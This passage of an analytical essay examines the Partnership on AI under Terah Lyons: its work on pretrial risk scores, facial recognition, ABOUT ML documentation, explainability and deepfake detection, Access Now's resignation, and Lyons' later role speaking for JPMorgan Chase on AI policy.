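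More recent research makes Ochigame's general suspicion more plausible. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found 249 instances of industry influence over regulation in 100 news articles, with the framing of public debate among the most common kinds. They also point to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which industry helped draft and in which human rights protections weakened at each stage until they were optional. But they did not try to measure how far companies succeed in capturing regulation, and the articles concern events from 2023 to 2025, long after the dispute over the draft.

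### What became of SB 10, and a tool for federal prisons

SB 10 never took effect. The bail industry collected enough signatures to force a referendum, and in November 2020 about 56 per cent of voters rejected the law, according to EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020). The ACLU and Human Rights Watch, both members of the Partnership, opposed the law, according to VentureBeat's *Californians reject Prop 25 push to replace cash bail with algorithms*. So did the state's Republican Party, which objected to the cost. Because the opponents were so mixed, the result is weak evidence of what Californians thought of risk scores.

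California kept cash bail, but the use of risk scores spread anyway. All 58 of the state's trial courts now use risk assessment tools to inform judges, who make the final decision, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026). The Center for Effective Public Policy (2025) reported that at least 35 counties use one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment. The council cites research that such tools can predict risk better than unaided human judgement. That research compares the tools with present practice, but people in the Partnership's discussions had thought it more appropriate to compare them with other reforms.

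Another California law, SB 36, requires agencies to validate their tools at least every three years and publish information about them, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release*. This resembles the Partnership's demand for audits, but a tool that predicts rearrest can pass a check against later arrests even when those arrests are skewed, as in the example of the two groups. In *A Line in the Sand* (2025), the Center for Justice Innovation urged a moratorium on any AI in the criminal legal system that would affect people's liberty.

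The First Step Act led to a tool called PATTERN, which predicts whether federal prisoners will be arrested again. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, Attorney General William Barr made PATTERN scores a factor in choosing which prisoners to move to home confinement. Anyone who scored above "minimum" risk would lose priority. An earlier version of the tool had rated 7 per cent of African American men and 30 per cent of white men as minimum risk, according to the Partnership on AI's *Taking a Stand Against AI Misuse*.

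Three researchers at the Partnership objected within weeks. In *Why PATTERN Should Not Be Used*, Fogliato, Xiang and Chouldechova (2020) pointed out that the tool was not designed to judge the danger of sending a prisoner home early, and that it ignored illnesses that make Covid-19 more deadly. They said it might still be useful for planning rehabilitation, its original purpose. The Regulatory Review's *Addressing an Algorithmic PATTERN of Bias* (2022) reported that the Justice Department was reviewing the tool for racial bias. Under Lyons, then, the Partnership's staff could say outright that a particular use of a technology was wrong, though in this case the user was the government and the objection was not to a product sold by one of the big member companies.

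### The facial recognition explainer

Facial recognition was a harder case because the Partnership's members included Amazon and Microsoft, two of the technology's best-known vendors, as well as the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had led or supported bans. After workshops with members and affected communities, the Partnership published *Understanding Facial Recognition Systems* in February 2020. Policy recommendations were "out of the scope" of the paper.

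The explainer describes how a system turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, called a template, and compares it with stored templates. Each comparison produces a match score, usually between 0 and 1, and the system reports a possible match when the score is above a threshold that people have set. Verification compares a face with one stored identity, for example to let an employee into a building. Identification searches a whole database for similar faces, as police do with a picture of a suspect.

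Raising the match threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones. False matches also increase with the size of the database. If a system wrongly matches one pair of faces in 100,000, a search through a million faces will return about ten wrong people. The Partnership stressed that a match score is not a measure of certainty, and that identical scores from Microsoft's and Amazon's systems do not mean the same thing. It also listed questions for officials to ask, including whether another method would achieve the same goal and whether the people in the database had consented.

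Legislators needed clearer definitions. The Partnership noted that San Francisco had to amend its facial recognition ban after accidentally outlawing the iPhones it issued to city employees. But the paper's definition excluded systems that guess a person's age, race, gender or mood, because they do not identify anyone. A legislator who copied that definition into a ban would leave those systems legal.

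The paper's approach was better suited to people who wanted safeguards than to people who wanted a ban. Better thresholds, testing and training can reduce the number of innocent people the police suspect, but they do not address the objection to mass surveillance. That objection grows stronger as the technology improves, because a more accurate system is better at following people around a city.

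### Access Now's resignation

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, had joined the Partnership in 2019. It said in its announcement that ethical principles could "only be a first step" and that binding safeguards had to follow. When the explainer came out, Access Now welcomed it as an important contribution and called again for red lines, according to the Partnership on AI's *Industry and Civil Society Organizations Demystify Facial Recognition Systems* (2020).

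Eight months later, in October 2020, Access Now resigned. Its letter complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and said it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and it concluded that the Partnership's publications could not be reconciled with that position. More governments were becoming open to bans, and Access Now preferred to focus its effort on those.

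Lyons replied through VentureBeat that changing industry practice "takes a lot of time" and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She said companies were already making some incremental choices because of their involvement. She cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a contest to detect deepfakes and the Partnership's work on fairness, but declined to name the companies involved in the fairness work. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most impact and would not always be "in the best position to take a stance".

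Neither side offered much evidence about the companies' conduct. Access Now could speak from a year's membership about how far companies consulted it, but its letter cited no particular request that a company had refused. Lyons was in a better position to give evidence, but what she gave was hard for outsiders to check, and taking part in a contest is not the same as changing a product. Amazon and Microsoft had temporarily stopped selling facial recognition to the police that June, during mass protests over racial justice. Lyons did not cite those pauses, and their timing suggests that public pressure influenced them more than the Partnership did.

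Her case-by-case defence is reasonable in general, since a small nonprofit cannot take a position on everything, but it is less convincing for facial recognition. In December 2019, Ochigame had pointed out that Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon all worked in that market, unlike the market for pretrial scores. Two months later, the Partnership published a paper on the technology that took no position on its use. One explanation is commercial interest, and another is that nearly all the experts agreed that existing risk scores were not ready, while facial recognition has uses ranging from unlocking a door to tracking a crowd. But the Partnership could have addressed a single use, such as police surveillance of public places, as its researchers did with PATTERN.

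The ACLU and Amnesty campaigned for bans while they belonged to the Partnership. Anna Bacciarelli of Amnesty said the Partnership's facial recognition meetings had been "critical in furthering" her organisation's analysis. Member organisations gave the Partnership staff time and the use of their names, and Access Now decided that it was no longer getting enough in return.

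## Voluntary standards for AI companies, and her later work at JPMorgan Chase

When Access Now left the Partnership in 2020, it complained that membership had not changed how the companies behaved. The Partnership's practical projects can help test this claim, because staff designed most of them for engineers and product teams. Under Lyons, these projects covered documenting AI systems, explaining their decisions, spotting fake videos and publishing risky research.

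### What ABOUT ML asked developers to record

A team that buys or reuses a machine learning system often cannot tell what data it was trained on or how its makers tested it. The Partnership started ABOUT ML in 2019 to make documenting this information normal practice across the industry. Raji and Yang (2019) noted in *ABOUT ML* that 47 of 50 published statements of AI principles mentioned transparency, but developers had no standard way to put it into practice.

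Researchers at three member companies suggested that the Partnership take on the work, according to the Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document*. They were Hanna Wallach of Microsoft, Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, and two researchers at IBM. People at all three companies had already helped write templates, including datasheets, which describe a dataset, and model cards, which describe a trained model's intended uses and test results. The templates ranged from one page to more than ten.

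ABOUT ML combined them into one set of suggestions. For a dataset, developers should record why they made it and who paid for it, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, and which judgement calls they made. For a model, they should cover its specification, training, evaluation, integration into a larger system, and maintenance.

The question about purpose helps people judge whether a dataset suits a new use. Suppose a hospital collects patient records to plan its staffing and states that purpose in the datasheet. An insurer who later wants to set prices with the same data would then know that the data may be unsuitable. But the Partnership on AI recognised that a company might not want to state its purpose because this could reveal its strategy. It also warned against documents so cumbersome that they only protect the developer from liability.

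The Partnership borrowed its procedure from the groups that set internet standards. Staff published a draft in July 2019 and collected public comments. A steering committee of 30 people from member organisations then approved new versions by "rough consensus". Raji and Yang wanted to add people left out of earlier templates, including civil rights groups and people the systems affect.

In late 2019 the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab ran three panels with 15 people in all. One had a rideshare driver, a medical student and an office worker. Another had five people on low incomes and two who worked with low-income communities, and the third had five people who helped to buy technology for public bodies or nonprofits. The panellists wanted developers to tell communities early and often what data they were collecting and why, and to give those communities a fair way to respond.

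This was more than most companies did, but only 15 people commented, on a draft that experts had written and a committee of members would approve. Fifteen of the 43 listed contributors worked for companies, so companies did not dominate the list, at least by number. Every founding company except Amazon had someone on it.

There is less evidence that organizations used ABOUT ML. The Partnership on AI claimed in its 2020 annual report that the National Security Council had cited ABOUT ML as a model for government agencies, but the link leads to recommendations from a different body, the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress. The first trial inside a company took place only in 2022, after Lyons had left, at an Irish startup whose software collects drug safety information from medical journals.

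The Partnership reported in *Improving Documentation in Practice* that the startup's team had followed the guidance "meticulously" but still had many questions about what to document, why and for whom. Workshops every two weeks helped, and the startup's chief technology officer said its documents became more targeted. *ABOUT ML in Practice* (2023) describes a later trial with the United Nations' humanitarian office. Both the startup and the UN office wanted to improve their documentation, and neither was a large AI developer.

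Model cards and datasheets spread so widely among large developers that Partnership staff later called them "quasi-standard", though the amount of detail varied. The Partnership's ABOUT ML project probably deserves little of the credit, because Google, Microsoft and IBM were using their own forms of documentation by 2019, when it had barely begun. The project may have helped other organisations learn about the templates.

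### Documentation becomes a legal duty

The Partnership's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* (Howell and Ifayemi, 2024) compared the documentation rules in eight policy frameworks for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build many products. The frameworks included both laws and voluntary codes.

| Framework | Legal force in 2024 | What developers should document or report |
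|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Technical details, information for companies building on the model, a public summary of training data, serious incidents |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Partly binding | Powerful models, their cybersecurity and the results of adversarial tests, all reported to the government |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Binding on countries that ratify it | Risks and safeguards, and enough information for people to seek remedies |
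| NIST risk management framework (US) | Voluntary | Risks, tests, data policies and environmental effects |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | Voluntary | Technical details, instructions for use, transparency reports, incidents |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Voluntary | Capabilities, limitations, suitable uses and risk assessments |
| OECD AI Principles | Voluntary | Meaningful information about data and how a system reaches its outputs |
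| UK white paper | Voluntary | Key decisions during a system's life |

Howell and Ifayemi found few conflicts between the frameworks, mainly because most contained so little detail. None prescribed what form a document should take. Howell and Ifayemi worried that national rules could become a patchwork, but also that governments might avoid this by agreeing on a "lowest common denominator". They wanted countries to agree on good practice and hold companies to it.

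The frameworks have since moved further apart. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025 and that month ordered the removal of other AI policies he considered barriers to innovation, according to Mondaq's *White House Advances Development of New Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*. In Europe, the AI Act's documentation duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data.

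Much of what the law now requires, especially the account of training data, resembles what ABOUT ML recommended in 2019, though the law added a penalty for companies that don't comply. The resemblance doesn't show that the Partnership influenced legislators, who could have found the same ideas in the original templates, but it does suggest that voluntary work can give legislators something to build on.

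Agreement on the details is still some way off. In September 2025 the US standards agency, NIST, published its *Extended Outline* for a standard on documenting datasets and models. It was still asking reviewers which parts of its templates to require, recommend or merely suggest.

### Explanations that mostly reached engineers

A model card describes a system in general, but someone who has lost a loan or a job because of the system usually wants to know the reason for that decision. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) looked at how organisations used software meant to supply such reasons. The team included researchers from the Partnership, IBM and Baidu.

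The researchers drew on two sets of interviews. Fiddler Labs, which sells tools for explaining AI, led about 20 interviews with data scientists who were not yet using explanations. The researchers also spoke to about 30 people at some 20 organisations, mostly members of the Partnership, about how they used explanations. About half of the organisations were companies.

The most common method was to score how much each fact about a person changed the model's prediction, usually by calculating its Shapley value. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a 40 per cent chance of repaying without using income or payment history. Adding income alone raises the figure to 60, adding payment history alone raises it to 50, and adding both raises it to 80. Income therefore adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, an average of 25. Payment history adds 10 or 20, an average of 15.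 The two averages add up to the full 40-point rise.

Applicants could probably understand a score like that, but they rarely saw one. Bhatt and colleagues found that the main users of explanations were engineers, who used them to find faults in their own models. In the eight deployments they summarised, five sets of explanations went to engineers, the others went to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, and none went to the people whose loans, insurance or posts were under review.

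Interviewees gave several reasons for this. A model may rely on a coincidence in its data, so its explanation makes no sense to an expert. Some explanations take too long to compute while a customer waits, and others could help an outsider reconstruct private training data. Many organisations had also never decided what they wanted explanations for. One researcher said that senior people strongly promoted them, but explaining a model sometimes became a formality.

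Members of the Partnership probably cared more about explanations than most organisations did, so the gap may have been wider elsewhere. The study also reflects well on Lyons, because the Partnership used its access to members to publish unflattering findings about them.

In February 2020 the Partnership held a one-day workshop for engineers, lawyers, academics and policymakers to discuss the gap. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reported that most of the discussion groups defined a good explanation partly by who needed it and what they wanted to do with it. That definition is sensible, but it left companies free to decide whether the people affected would get an explanation.

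### Deepfakes, labels and a record of failures

The Partnership's work on media attracted more participants. In September 2019 Facebook, Microsoft and the Partnership announced the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to build software to detect videos in which AI had altered a person's face or voice. A Partnership committee of technology companies, media organisations and civil society groups oversaw the contest. Lyons later cited it when she answered Access Now.

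Facebook announced the contest's results in June 2020. The 2,114 participants could train their detectors on more than 100,000 clips that Facebook had made with paid actors. The best model on the public test was right 82.56 per cent of the time. The winner, which had ranked fourth on that test, scored 65.18 per cent on a hidden test with unfamiliar videos. About half the hidden clips were fake, so guessing would have scored around 50 per cent.

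The drop suggests that the detectors had partly learned features specific to Facebook's own fakes. Detectors still tend to do worse on kinds of fakes not in their training data, which is one reason companies now also attach records of where a picture or video came from.

In March 2020, the Partnership drew six recommendations from the contest. In June, it and the nonprofit First Draft published 12 principles for how social media companies should label manipulated media. The companies were labelling more posts by then, but researchers knew little about whether the labels worked.

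The clearest signs of adoption came later, in case studies that supporters of a set of guidelines called the Synthetic Media Framework submit about their own work. These case studies include Partnership on AI's *How Microsoft and LinkedIn gave users detailed context about media* and an account by Truepic, an image verification company, of documenting more than 500 attacks in Ukraine. Companies choose which cases to submit, so these are probably their better ones, but they do describe particular products.

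In November 2020 the Partnership also launched the AI Incident Database, with more than 1,000 reports of systems that had caused or nearly caused harm. A company planning a translation service could search it and learn that police had reportedly arrested a man after software translated his "good morning" post as "attack them". The database was modelled on aviation authorities' accident records, but it relied on volunteers to find and submit reports, while airlines are required to report accidents.

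### When to publish risky research

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but held back the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. Many researchers objected that without the model they could neither check the claimed danger nor study defences. But OpenAI could not recall a model after releasing it. It published larger versions in stages and released the full one that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

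The Partnership worked on the wider problem for the next two years, and in December 2020 it helped run a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, on overseeing AI research. It published six recommendations in May 2021, a few months after Lyons left. The Partnership asked researchers to disclose more about their work and talk openly about its possible harms. It asked heads of laboratories to consider those harms earlier in a project and to praise staff who identify them. It also asked conferences to make possible harms part of peer review and to set up a separate review for risky papers.

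The recommendations were modest, and the field was already moving in that direction. In 2020, a year before the Partnership published its advice, NeurIPS had required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. In 2021 it replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. The Partnership later returned to the GPT-2 problem in its guidance on deploying foundation models, which is also voluntary. The advice depends on how capable the model is and how widely the developer releases it.

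### Speaking for a bank

Lyons sits on the management teams of JPMorgan Chase's government relations department and its data and analytics office, according to MIT Technology Review. She now helps to represent the bank's interests to governments, which is a different kind of job from her one at the Partnership. She told Congress in 2018 that the Partnership was not a lobbying organisation.

In a late 2025 interview with the Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest American banks, Lyons said that every use of AI at JPMorgan Chase "undergoes a rigorous review process". She said that for high-risk decisions such as credit, the bank relies on "highly constrained, proprietary models where every action is transparent and traceable". More than 200,000 employees had access to the bank's general AI tools, and she estimated that half the workforce used them actively.

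Her claim about reviews is plausible, partly because banks have had to carry them out. In 2019, Bhatt and colleagues reported that regulations required financial organisations to put every machine learning model they deployed through an internal audit. The auditors tested whether a model's design was sound, then compared its predictions with what happened. If JPMorgan Chase reviews AI more carefully than most technology companies do, that is better evidence for binding rules than for voluntary ones.

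The claim about credit is harder to judge, because Lyons did not say who can trace the decisions. An auditor may be able to trace every step of a model while the applicant learns little. American law already requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, but the explainability study found that the models' explanations went to loan officers.

Lyons said the bank supported "clear guardrails", respect for existing rules and a "pro-innovation policy approach that allows the private sector to advance new technology". It wanted to avoid "a fragmented framework that could hinder innovation", though she did not say which rules she considered fragmented. The complaint is reasonable for a bank that operates in many states and countries, since several sets of paperwork can cost a lot without making anyone safer.

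Some of this resembles the 2016 White House report she helped produce, which also favored adapting existing rules over writing broad new ones. In the interview, Lyons stressed the harm a patchwork of rules would do to innovation, an objection that a single weak rule would satisfy. The Partnership also warned against a patchwork, but Howell and Ifayemi wanted governments to agree on a high standard.

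The larger change is that Lyons did not mention civil society organisations or a role for the public in setting rules during the interview. In 2019 she had called a conversation about AI ethics that ignored power "impoverished", and had wanted the least powerful people included. Now she spoke of customers as people the bank would serve better. The questions were about the bank, however, so she had little reason to bring up these subjects, and an executive speaking for her employer may hold views she does not express. Although the interview is good evidence of JPMorgan Chase's position, it is therefore weak evidence that Lyons has changed her mind.

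In February 2025, OSTP asked for comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. JPMorgan Chase was among thousands who responded, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. Lyons had worked at OSTP in 2016 on the public's 161 replies to an earlier request.

JPMorgan Chase's dealings with its suppliers show how a law can spread good practice. In February 2026 the bank's purchasing department sent a letter, which Lyons did not sign, telling companies that sell it AI systems to build in record keeping, human oversight and ways to disclose AI-generated content (Fox, 2026, *Providers of AI systems carrying transparency obligations under national and supra-national laws*). The bank needed these features to meet its own legal duties. The hope for ABOUT ML was also that buyers would ask for better records, but the buyers on its panel had no such legal duties.

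JPMorgan Chase has voiced more concern about AI in 2026. Its annual filing listed AI as a separate risk for the first time, according to *AI won't stay in its risk category* (Raman Jones, 2026). In July its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, compared giving people access to Anthropic's Mythos model to "giving ballistic missiles to individuals".

That month Dimon also began calling other chief executives to recruit them to a coalition on AI risk, according to *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking* (Almazora, 2026), which relayed a Reuters report. By early August more than 40 companies had joined, from banking, energy, telecommunications and other industries. They plan to share what they know about how companies use AI, its risks and the safeguards it needs, and to coordinate with federal regulators. Almazora mentioned neither Lyons nor any civil society organisation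 among the members.
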